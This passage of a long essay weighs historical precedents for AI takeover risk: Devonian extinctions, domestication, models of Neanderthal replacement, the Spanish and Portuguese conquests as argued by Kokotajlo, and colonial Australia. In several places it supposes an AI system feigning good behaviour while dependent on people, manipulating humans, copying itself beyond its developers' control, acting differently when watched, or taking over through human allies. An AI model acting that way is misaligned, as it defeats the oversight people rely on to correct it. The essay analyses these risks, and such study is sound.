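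They then argue that AI currently meets none of the three conditions. AI systems do not compete with people for resources, because people supply their electricity, chips and raw materials. They cannot physically hunt anyone, and would need control of weapons of mass destruction to kill on a large scale. Their effect on the climate depends on what people choose to build. A superintelligence would understand that it needed humans, much as humans need the plants that produce oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. It could regard people as unnecessary only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

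This list of conditions is useful, and it is largely right about dependence for now. But it offers limited reassurance, because the conditions can change and people have strong reasons to change them. A company that automates its factories cuts its costs, and a country that hands more of its defence to machines may gain an advantage over a rival, so somebody will argue for going ahead at each checkpoint. A misaligned system could also behave well while it needed people. Richards and colleagues consider whether such a system might manipulate humans into building things for it, and recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation. These measures are sensible against today's frauds, but they may not work against a system much better at persuasion than the people it is deceiving.

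The Devonian example shows that a party can cause mass extinction without superior intelligence, but it doesn't show that superior intelligence is harmless. The plants also did their damage without intending to. The comparison with oxygen has a similar problem, because needing a group of living things gives one a reason to keep enough of them but no reason to let them decide anything. Humans depend on plants, and have still cleared enormous areas of forest and decided which plants will grow on much of the remaining land.

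### Mutualism and domestication

Richards and colleagues think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, is far more likely between humans and AI than competition. Natural selection often produces it, and humans have formed such relationships. Dogs are the most popular example, and kpurens mentions them as a reason for hope. Dogs get food and shelter from people, who get help and company in return. There are also vastly more dogs than wolves.

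Domestication could also be a model in the opposite direction, with humans as the breeders and AI as the dog. People changed the temperament of dogs by choosing which ones would reproduce, and developers shape AI systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. This is closer to how AI is made than past extinctions are, since mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. But dog breeders were always more capable than their dogs and had time to inspect the results, and no species is known to have bred another cleverer than itself.

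Cattle show why a species' survival should not be equated with its success. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct, while domestic cattle number more than a billion. Few large mammals have gained more in population from the rise of humans. But people decide where cattle live, which of them breed and when they die. People have also bred them to be docile, so they are less able to live without people than their ancestors were. People protect a herd's interests to the extent that its owner profits from doing so or others insist on better treatment.

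If humans had the same relation to a superintelligence, they would avoid extinction but still suffer an existential catastrophe as the term is usually defined. They might also survive only as long as they were useful. During the twentieth century, tractors and lorries took over horses' work in rich countries, and people bred far fewer horses.

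## Neanderthals and other extinct human species

Unlike mammoths, Neanderthals could nearly match modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) at planning and making tools. They hunted large animals and made varied stone tools. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) describes their brains as essentially the same size as those of modern humans. Yet they disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans settling in Europe. Their disappearance therefore bears on whether one party must be much more capable than another to displace it.

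### Dates, numbers and inherited DNA

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of their overlap with *Homo sapiens* in that region to around 47,000 years ago. Some *Homo sapiens* may have arrived earlier, since a child's tooth from a cave in the Rhône Valley appears to be about 54,000 years old.

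How long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped depends on the area considered. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (Shultz, Montrey and Shultz, 2018) cites an estimate of 2,600 to 5,400 years for Europe. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) gives 10,000 to 15,000 years for Europe and the Levant together. In some smaller areas the two species may never have met. Radiocarbon dates on bone tools from Belgium, for example, suggest that they did not live there at the same time.

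There were never many Neanderthals. Geneticists estimate their effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate as the real one. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) cites an effective size of 3,000 to 3,900, and a Princeton team has since lowered its estimate from 3,400 to 2,400, according to UNIAN's *Neanderthals Did Not Go Extinct Because of the Climate*. The number alive at one time was larger, probably between 5,000 and 70,000, though *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* takes one genetic analysis to imply 75,000 to 150,000.

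The two species also had children together. In 2010 geneticists estimated that people with ancestry from outside Africa get 1–4% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and later estimates are close to 2%. That needn't imply much contact. In the model of *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans* (2011), exchanging one pair of individuals between the two populations about every 77 generations could produce the 1–4%. The traces are also one-sided. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that all 13 *Homo sapiens* genomes from Eurasia older than 40,000 years contain Neanderthal DNA, while none of the 16 Neanderthals from the species' last 10,000 years or so shows a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. Nobody knows why, though the children of mixed couples may mostly have grown up among *Homo sapiens*.

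### Climate and competition

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, tested the long-standing explanation that abrupt climate swings in Europe in this period were enough to cause the extinction. He used a computer model in which Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* moved across a changing landscape, competed for the same food and occasionally interbred, and he could switch each process on or off. The climate swings mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but they did not eliminate Neanderthals everywhere. The model produced a realistic extinction only when *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. The model does not include a reason for this advantage, but his institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, suggests better hunting, more resistance to disease or higher fertility.

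A newer simulation supports his conclusion about climate but not his conclusion about the advantage *Homo sapiens* had. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues at the University of Cantabria estimated how much food each part of Europe offered between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, then ran thousands of simulated histories. Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction* reports that environmental changes often emptied a region of Neanderthals but caused complete extinction in fewer than 2% of runs. The risk rose steeply once *Homo sapiens* spread in greater numbers, and they did not need to be cleverer or better equipped. They occupied land that Neanderthals had left during bad periods, which kept Neanderthals from returning when conditions improved and isolated the remaining groups from one another.

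The two models may disagree because they treat small groups differently. In a model that follows individual groups, isolation and bad luck can wipe out the last few survivors, whereas a model based on average densities tends to need stronger pressure to produce extinction.

### Small numbers and bad luck

Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without *Homo sapiens*, using software that conservationists use for endangered animals. They gave the simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and ran each population for up to 10,000 years. At the levels of harmful mutation known from living people, inbreeding alone threatened only populations of about 50.

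Allee effects did far more damage. The term refers to the difficulties that animals face when there are few of them, such as finding a mate or enough partners for a hunt. The model represents these with one formula:

share of women giving birth each year = p₀ × N ÷ (N + A)

Here p₀ is the share of women who would give birth each year if population size did not limit births, N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. The simulations used a p₀ of 0.33, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lowers the share to 0.25, or one birth every four years, and all ten simulated populations then died out. Average gaps between births among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year gap is not unusual.

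But if such an ordinary change is fatal, it is hard to explain how Neanderthals lasted for nearly 400,000 years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a very long time before several kinds of bad luck coincide. They also accept that *Homo sapiens* may have hastened the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them from one another. The second point seems necessary, because luck alone doesn't explain why Neanderthals died out just after *Homo sapiens* arrived.

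*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) examines DNA that passes only from mother to child. All but two of the 22 late Neanderthals with usable sequences belonged to a single maternal lineage, which began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France. The population had evidently shrunk into a refuge and then spread out again. The population fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago to its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. One of the team told the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities that low diversity and isolation may have contributed to the extinction.

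However, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found little sign of genetic decline in DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France. Harmful mutations were not significantly more common in late Neanderthals than in earlier ones. The best-preserved genome also lacked the long identical stretches that result from mating between close relatives and that geneticists had found in Neanderthals from Siberia. This counts against a slow genetic deterioration, but Neanderthals may always have carried harmful mutations that began to matter only when they had competitors. The late fall in numbers is compatible with Allee effects, but it began after *Homo sapiens* had arrived, so competition could also explain it.

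### Migration without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether Neanderthals would have disappeared even if they had been as good at surviving as modern humans. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. When a band dies out, a copy of another band, chosen at random, usually takes its place, but occasionally the replacement comes from Africa.

If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, *Homo sapiens* always replace Neanderthals eventually. Bands of *Homo sapiens* may die out in Europe many times, but more will arrive, and Neanderthals cannot return once they are extinct. If migration runs both ways at equal rates, the species with the larger home population is more likely to survive, and its odds are roughly the square of the ratio between the two populations. For example, if Africa had three times as many bands as Europe, the odds would be about nine to one in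 favour of *Homo sapiens*.

Shultz and colleagues replied with a similar model that includes an advantage. They placed 50 Neanderthal and 50 *Homo sapiens* bands in a line. When a band dies at the border between the species, *Homo sapiens* take the vacant place with probability f. The standard formula for a random walk of this kind gives their chance of taking the whole line:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − f) ÷ f)⁵⁰)

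The chance is 50% when f is 0.50. It rises to about 88% at 0.51 and 98% at 0.52, so an advantage far too small for archaeologists to detect would make the outcome almost certain.

They also argue that chance works too slowly. For the replacement to finish within 10,000 years without any advantage, bands in their model would have to last only about four years each, which is too short for a child to grow up. That objection depends heavily on the shape of the model, because the time replacement takes by chance grows with the square of the length of the line of bands. Kolodny and Feldman ran a version with 100 bands in a line only ten places long. Each territory changed hands a median of 28 times before one species was gone, or about once every 430 years over 12,000 years.

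A better objection is that one-way migration may itself reflect an advantage, since something must explain why one species could settle in the other's territory and not the reverse. Another good objection is that if neither side had an advantage, Neanderthals should sometimes have pushed into Africa, where nobody has found their remains. Shultz and colleagues add that *Homo sapiens* replaced three groups of archaic humans, which would happen by luck only one time in eight. But those cases aren't independent, because a larger population in Africa could have favored *Homo sapiens* in all three.

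It therefore seems more likely than not that modern humans had some advantage. But in biology, fitness only means leaving more descendants. *Living on the edge*, a 2019 demographic modelling paper, found that lowering the survival of the youngest children by less than 1.5% would have driven Neanderthals extinct within 2,000 years. Shultz and colleagues stress that Neanderthals could have been as intelligent as modern humans, or more so, and still have lost out to them.

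### A cultural advantage that feeds on itself

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, propose a specific advantage. They start from the equations that ecologists use for two competing species. For Neanderthals, the equation is

dN₁/dt = r × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + b × N₂) ÷ M₁)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, r is the natural growth rate, b measures how far the two need the same resources, and M₁ is the number of Neanderthals that the land can support. In most such models M₁ is fixed. Here it depends on culture: better skills let the land support more people, and more people invent and preserve more skills.

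Two species with identical brains can then end up in different stable states, one numerous and skilled, the other sparse and less skilled. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the model in which M jumps from a low value to a high one once enough people have a useful skill, such as making small stone blades. A low-skill population facing a high-skill one dies out if b is greater than the low value of M divided by the high one. If the skill doubles the number of people the land can support, Neanderthals die out whenever b exceeds one half. The replacement can also happen in two waves, in which a sparse population of newcomers lives alongside the residents for a long time before a denser one displaces the residents.

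The model assumes a cultural difference at the start, but archaeologists still disagree about whether there was one. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the burst of art and new tools in Europe may have been a result of the encounter between the two species rather than the cause of the replacement. Marcus Feldman, a Stanford biologist, also co-wrote the cultural model. The two models don't contradict each other, because each shows only that its mechanism would have been enough to cause the replacement.

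### The last human lineage

*Homo sapiens* once shared the world with several other human species. The Denisovans, Asian relatives of the Neanderthals, left DNA in people living in Oceania today. A very small-bodied species, *Homo floresiensis*, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, around the time *Homo sapiens* reached the region. Researchers know much less about how these groups disappeared than about how the Neanderthals did.

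A reader commenting on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* argues that our lineage outcompeted every other large-brained, upright ape of the past seven million years. The reader thinks people will probably suffer the same fate if advanced AI becomes ecologically competitive with them.

The fact that only one human lineage survives does not show what happened to the others. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and whichever human species lasted longest would end up alone. The comment cites *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* as species that lost out, but all three vanished long before *Homo sapiens* existed. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old and predate any firm evidence of *Homo sapiens* on the island. The later extinctions support the worried reading better. Neanderthals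 and *Homo floresiensis* had both survived earlier changes of climate, and both disappeared at about the time *Homo sapiens* arrived. *Homo sapiens* therefore probably contributed to their extinction, though not necessarily by being more intelligent.

### Slow displacement and AI

The extinction of the Neanderthals supports the possibility that AI could displace people gradually, without decisive superiority or an attack. A group that makes up 1% of a population can become 99% of it in 5,000 years, or 200 generations, by growing only about 5% faster per generation than its rival. Nobody alive at any point would notice much change. The same process could happen faster in an economy. If firms run by AI systems produced 1% of output, and their output grew by 20% a year relative to everyone else's, they would produce half of all output after about 25 years. Whether people also lost control would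 depend on who owned and directed those firms.

People today are not few and scattered as Neanderthals were, so the risk of bad luck in small groups does not apply to humanity now. The comparison with AI has to rest on rates of growth, but for now people decide how many AI systems to build and run, whereas Neanderthals had no such control over the number of *Homo sapiens*. Kolodny and Feldman's one-way migration does have a possible parallel in AI. If developers keep releasing new systems, and a loss of control would be permanent, people would have to keep control of every system, though they can also stop the releases.

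The disappearance of the Neanderthals is poor evidence that intelligence decides contests between human species. They would probably have disappeared if *Homo sapiens* had been cleverer, but several models produce the same result from population size, fertility or culture alone. Their disappearance is therefore about as likely whether or not intelligence was decisive, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The replacement also took thousands of years, so it is weak evidence about how a sudden takeover would go.

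Neanderthals interbred with *Homo sapiens* and have billions of living descendants, so some researchers prefer to say that *Homo sapiens* absorbed them. Interbreeding has no clear counterpart in AI. AI systems learn from human writing, so they might preserve much of human culture after displacing the people who made it, but they would not be those people's descendants.

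## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

*Homo sapiens* took thousands of years to replace the Neanderthals, but the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés and his allies brought down the Aztec empire in little more than two years. The Spanish and the Aztecs were both human, so a difference in innate intelligence doesn't explain the result. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), uses this conquest and two others from the same period to argue that an AI system might not need an overwhelming lead to take over, whereas sceptics often assume it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. In all three conquests, a small force gained control of a large region while holding a tiny fraction of the power in it.

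### Three campaigns

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000. Cortés destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. In September he fought the independent state of Tlaxcala and then allied with it. In November he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months.

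Cortés's expedition was illegal, and in 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force about twice as large to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, surprised Narváez and took over his soldiers. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died in the fighting that followed, and Cortés escaped by night with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and the city fell that August.

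Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire had some 10 million people, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*. Its ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. He agreed to meet Pizarro, who said he came in peace. Pizarro's men ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him prisoner. His armies held back, probably fearing for his safety, and Pizarro gave orders in his name for months before killing him. Pizarro then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions and installed puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

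In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan the seizure of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. He forced Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to submit in 1507, but had to leave when some of his captains deserted, and did not secure the port until 1515. He took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it the same year. In 1511 he captured Malacca, a rich city-state on the strait between India and China.

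### From conquistadors to AI systems

Kokotajlo agrees that technology mattered. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had seen horses, steel or gunpowder before. But they could still kill a man in armour, and the Spaniards had few guns and little powder. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

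He therefore thinks the conquerors also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, and that it came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and the larger islands of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been attacking ports and building forts along the African coast for generations. Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never heard of him. Kokotajlo draws four lessons for AI:

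1. A small force can win with very few resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. In the case of AI, one group of people with AI advisers might defeat everyone else, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who did not.
2. A moderate advantage can be enough. An AI system might need no new weapons, only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda. In a world full of AI systems that people control, a system somewhat better than the rest might get free and win.
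3. A conqueror can start out ignorant. Cortés knew of the Aztecs only from rumours and learned as he went. An AI system that learned quickly could do the same.
4. A divided side can win. The Spaniards fought one another in both Mexico and Peru, so rivalry between AI systems might not protect people.

The claim is only that such conquests are occasionally possible, and one true case is enough to show that. But the argument is useful only if the conquerors' advantages really were modest, and many historians think this account leaves out most of the people who did the conquering.

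### The role of indigenous allies

In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent histories, Dyck (2024) considers it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, because the armies that did so were mostly indigenous. On the figures above, Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the force that besieged Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall has done much to correct the popular picture. According to a Publishers Weekly review of his 2003 book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he shows that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

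The Tlaxcalans had kept out of the Aztec empire for decades and saw an alliance with the Spanish as a chance to destroy it. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that they expected to benefit because a victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the places it defeated but left their politics, religion and trade alone. Spain was beginning to impose direct rule, which the Tlaxcalans had no reason to anticipate. They still kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century, partly by reminding the Spanish crown how loyal they had been.

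This weakens the claim that the Spaniards won through superior cunning. Restall now avoids the phrase "native allies", because in many cases local leaders formed the alliances. If the Tlaxcalans recruited Cortés as much as he recruited them, some of the strategy that brought down Tenochtitlan was theirs. The sources also favour the Spaniards. *Los conquistadores* (Restall and Fernández-Armesto, 2013) describes the reports that conquistadors had to send to the king, listing their services and asking for rewards. A man seeking a governorship had reason to praise his own judgement and leave out the indigenous warriors who fought beside him.

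Kokotajlo wrote his essay after reading only Wikipedia, then tried to test it. In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he recorded predictions with probabilities before reading William Prescott's long history of both conquests, and published the results afterwards. He judged that the Aztecs had misunderstood Spanish weapons and tactics, and that Pizarro had learned from Cortés. He had given a 65% probability that the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy, but could not decide whether this was true. He had expected armour to be the most important technology, but after reading Prescott he ranked horses first.

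Writing down predictions in advance is good practice, and few people who argue from history do it. However, Prescott's histories, published in the 1840s, are a poor test of whether the Spaniards were unusually cunning. Dyck holds Prescott responsible for a tradition that makes brave and resourceful Europeans the main actors. One commenter recommended Restall's work instead, and Kokotajlo replied that it seemed at least as slanted as Prescott's, though worth reading.

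The newer histories explain how so few Spaniards could win, but they do not refute his conclusion, because the Spaniards still ended up ruling their former allies. A similar takeover by AI would look more like a conflict between humans, in which one side relied heavily on AI systems and could not get rid of them afterwards, than a war between humans and machines.

### Smallpox and the Inca civil war

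Many of the essay's readers objected that smallpox had defeated the Aztecs and Incas, who had no immunity to it. The force sent to arrest Cortés brought smallpox to Mexico in 1520, and the disease killed Moctezuma's successor that autumn. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, spread ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s. Their deaths led to a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

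Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had seized the emperor, ruled through him and fled. The disease also killed Cortés's allies, and the Aztecs still had a huge army for the final siege. Even so, Kokotajlo added a caveat to the essay limiting its conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three histories. He estimates that without the disease Cortés had definitely more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%.

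The numbers partly support him. If 500 Spaniards faced 5 million people, each faced 10,000. If disease had killed nine-tenths of the population, each would still have faced 1,000, and the conquest would be nearly as surprising. But an epidemic does more than reduce numbers. An empire that loses its ruler, heir and generals within months may be unable to use the soldiers it has left, as happened to the Incas. Still, disease alone was not enough to let adventurers take over states. No small band of outsiders took over France in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people.

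Smallpox probably mattered most after the victories. By most estimates, war, forced labour and repeated epidemics reduced the native population of central Mexico by 80% or more over the following century. Kokotajlo himself wonders whether disease allowed the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate the region. A few thousand Spaniards would have found it much harder to hold a country whose population had recovered from the war. The campaigns are therefore better evidence that a small force can seize power than that it can keep it without some further advantage.

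### The limits of European power in Asia and Africa

Kokotajlo's main reply about disease is that it didn't help Albuquerque win. His opponents in the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese, and also had guns.

In his article *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local allies and, above all, to European deference towards powerful states elsewhere. He denies that it depended on better armies. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans held little more than coastal ports outside the Americas until well into the eighteenth century, and often only because the local ruler allowed it. In a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review, Sharman writes that Europeans knew they had little chance against the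 much larger forces of the Asian empires.

He also points to North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburg rulers of Spain committed far more men and money than Cortés or Pizarro had and gained almost nothing. The invaders had the same weapons and long experience of war as the conquistadors, but their opponents also had horses, steel and guns, had fought Iberians for centuries and suffered no new epidemic.

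Sharman may go too far in playing down technology. Portuguese ships carried heavier guns than most vessels they met, which let them tax trade on seas they could never have controlled by numbers alone. In the Americas, the technological gap was probably wider than Kokotajlo suggests. Horses, iron weapons and infantry drilled to fight in close order had been used in Europe and Asia since ancient times, so a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages over the Aztecs. If the conquistadors' technology was far superior, their conquests are weaker evidence of what an AI system could do with a small lead.

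The three campaigns also support one another less than they seem to. Albuquerque's shows that a small European force could win without help from disease, but he captured only harbours and one city-state. The two vast territories that fell to small forces were in the Americas, where disease, unfamiliar weapons and internal conflict all helped the invaders. None of the three campaigns shows a small force conquering a large land empire without those advantages. The British East India Company later came closer in India, but it took a century.

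### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo rejects the charge that he picked his cases to fit his argument. He argues that three such conquerors from one small part of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. He adds that he had not heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but predicted from the other two cases that there would be a third, and then found it.

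This was a real prediction, but it was easy to fulfil because he was looking for a success, and a period with hundreds of expeditions was likely to contain another one even if many others failed. A Macmillan history textbook describes several failures in North America, and Restall and Fernández-Armesto follow the career of Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, whom they regard as more typical than Cortés. Albuquerque also had failures.

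| Leader and date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque and Fernando Coutinho, 1510 | Calicut, India | The defenders drove them out and killed Coutinho |
| Albuquerque, 1513 | Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea | His scaling ladders broke and he withdrew |
| Juan Ponce de León, 1521 | Florida | Calusa warriors fatally wounded him |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, 1526 | Coast of Georgia | Sickness and attacks ended his settlement |
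| Narváez, 1528 | Florida to Texas | Of some 300 men who marched inland, four reached Mexico |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1536 | Highland Colombia | He gained control after losing three-quarters of his 800 Spaniards |
| Hernando de Soto, 1539 | South-eastern North America | He had over 600 men, found no second Peru and died on the way |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1569 | Interior of Colombia | Nearly 500 Spaniards and 1,500 indigenous people died for no gain |

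Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but the defeat at Aden, though small, left the Portuguese unable to close the Red Sea, and spices continued to reach Egypt by that route. Cortés had defeated Narváez in 1520. The two commanders had similar weapons and training, yet in the same region and period Cortés won one of the most famous victories in history and Narváez led one of the worst disasters.

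Nobody seems to have published a count of attempted conquests and how many succeeded. Making one would be difficult because historians would have to decide whether a raid qualifies as an attempt and how long a conquest must last to qualify as a success. The table is not a substitute because it lists cases chosen to illustrate failure.

Some of the failed conquests are also poor comparisons for AI risk. De Soto was looking for an empire to capture, but there was none. Spaniards eventually concluded, as Macmillan puts it, that there was "only one Mexico and one Peru". A British Academy paper notes that the centralised farming empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. In Chile, the Mapuche, who had no emperor to capture, killed the governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553 and kept fighting, as TheCollector's *5 Lesser-Known Conquistadors Who Shaped the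 New World* recounts. Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler and used his existing chain of command. A modern state also has a chain of command, along with payment systems and power grids that a few people can operate, so in this respect it is more like the Inca empire than the Mapuche.

A low success rate would not be very reassuring if there were many attempts. If each attempt by an AI system had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 5% and the 20 are invented, and the attempts would probably not be independent, since people would tighten their controls after the first failure. The Aztecs had no failed attempt to learn from, because the Spanish expedition that reached their coast in 1518, the year before Cortés arrived, traded there and left.

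The commenter who recommended Restall also objected to the word "conquest", because Spain took generations to control most of the people it claimed to rule. Kokotajlo answered that the important moment is when the losing side loses its last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst consequences come a century later. This is the right test for AI too, but it is hard to apply at the time. Manco Inca thought he still had a chance in 1536, and historians can't be sure he was wrong.

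### The seizure of land in Australia

The Spaniards wanted gold and silver, and people to work the mines and fields. That gave them a reason to keep their subjects alive, though not to treat them well. British colonists in Australia, by contrast, mainly wanted land.

In January 1788 a British fleet landed about a thousand people, most of them convicts, at Sydney Cove. Britain made no treaty with the Aboriginal people and treated the continent as if nobody owned it. When the settler John Batman tried to buy land from Aboriginal elders near what is now Melbourne in 1835, the governor declared the deal void, saying the land already belonged to the Crown. Smallpox killed many people around Sydney in 1789, and over the following decades sheep farmers spread inland, occupying waterholes and hunting grounds, and settlers and police killed many of those who resisted. Estimates of the Aboriginal population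 in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million. By 1900 it was around 100,000. The High Court of Australia rejected the idea that the land had belonged to nobody only in 1992.

Aboriginal Australians had no central government for an invader to capture. This slowed the occupation of the continent, which took more than a century, but they still lost their land. Convicts and free migrants did most of the work for the colonists, who therefore had little economic reason in the south-east to protect the people they displaced. Cattle stations in the north later relied on Aboriginal workers, often paying them little or nothing.

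Some fear that a superintelligence would want resources rather than subjects, and this case fits that fear better than the fall of Tenochtitlan does. Much of the damage followed from thousands of separate decisions to graze sheep, and it did not require a plan to exterminate anyone. The case also shows how law can help the stronger side. The colonists had courts and property rights, but these protected the people whom the British recognised as owners. If AI systems, or the people who owned them, gained enough influence over the rules, existing rights might protect everyone else poorly. However, people today write the laws that govern AI, while Aboriginal people had no part in writing the colony's laws.

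### Colonialism as a precedent for economic collapse

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay from Oxford's economics department, Carvalho (2025) also turns to colonial history, but he is concerned about the people who control AI rather than a rebellion by machines. He asks what could happen if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of mental tasks, and a small group of people controlled it. In the worst case, the economy becomes extraordinarily concentrated, democratic institutions break down and most people lose their ability to do productive work. He considers this unlikely but possible, and thinks its closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism.

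Carvalho argues that people's abilities could fall while those of AI systems rise. Suppose an AI system improves from beating half of all programmers to beating 85%. Students who read about this have less reason to learn programming, so the next generation of programmers is weaker, and the same system beats perhaps 95% of them. Firms then automate more of the work. Children who grow up among unemployed adults also have fewer people to learn skills and habits from, which weakens the next generation further.

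He compares this loop with what happened when colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their families and suppressed rituals, hunting and traditional government. Many communities lost skills and institutions they had maintained for thousands of years, and the loss of role models made it harder for people to continue the old way of life or succeed in the new one.

The comparison holds best for this last step, since people everywhere learn skills from those around them. It is weaker for the cause, because colonial governments used force, including taking children from their families, while Carvalho's loop can begin without it. Indigenous communities also lost their land, and it is hard to know how much they would have suffered if they had kept it. If losing land caused most of the harm, the precedent suggests that who owns AI matters more than how well people keep up their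 skills. Carvalho's proposals are partly consistent with this, since they begin with competition policy to limit economic control.

### How an AI system's position would differ

The conquerors had a base that their opponents could not reach. Ships from Cuba and Spain brought Cortés more men, horses and powder after his flight from Tenochtitlan, and Spain could lose an entire expedition and send another. An AI system has no such base, because it runs on computers that people own and can switch off. This makes a takeover less likely. The protection would weaken if a system copied itself to machines outside its developers' control. It could then reinforce itself by running more copies.

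Nobody in Mexico had shaped Cortés's goals or tested his behaviour before he arrived, whereas developers train, test and monitor AI systems. This is probably the most important reason to expect a better outcome with AI. Monitoring can fail, as it did for Atahualpa, whose scouts observed the Spaniards on their march before he walked into their ambush. How much these measures help with AI depends on whether a system behaves the same way when it detects that people are watching.

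Starting inside a society also gives an AI system advantages that make a takeover more likely. Cortés had to fight his way inland and speak through interpreters, whereas AI systems already know human languages, and companies and governments give them access to files and software. People who rely on a system every day may hesitate to shut it down at the first sign of trouble.

People have had more warning about AI than the Aztecs or Incas had about the Spanish. Warning helped Japan, whose government learned from Dutch traders that an American fleet was coming before it arrived in 1853. Japan was far behind in military technology, but it kept its independence and had a modern army and navy within a few decades. Its warrior class, the samurai, still lost their position, and Carvalho uses them as a milder example of what AI might do. A reader of the essay asked why small, capable groups don't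 take over weak countries today, and suggested that leading powers might punish them. Those powers would have good reason to unite against an AI system that openly tried to seize a country, but less reason to stop one that was helping them against a rival.

The role of human allies probably makes the comparison more worrying. The Tlaxcalans were experienced in war and politics, and joining the Spaniards was a reasonable way to defeat an enemy that had threatened them for decades. They misjudged what the Spaniards would do after the victory, and by then it was too late to choose differently. A government at war, or a company close to bankruptcy, could have equally good reasons to give an AI system more authority than it would in calmer times.

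## The East India Company and the modern corporation

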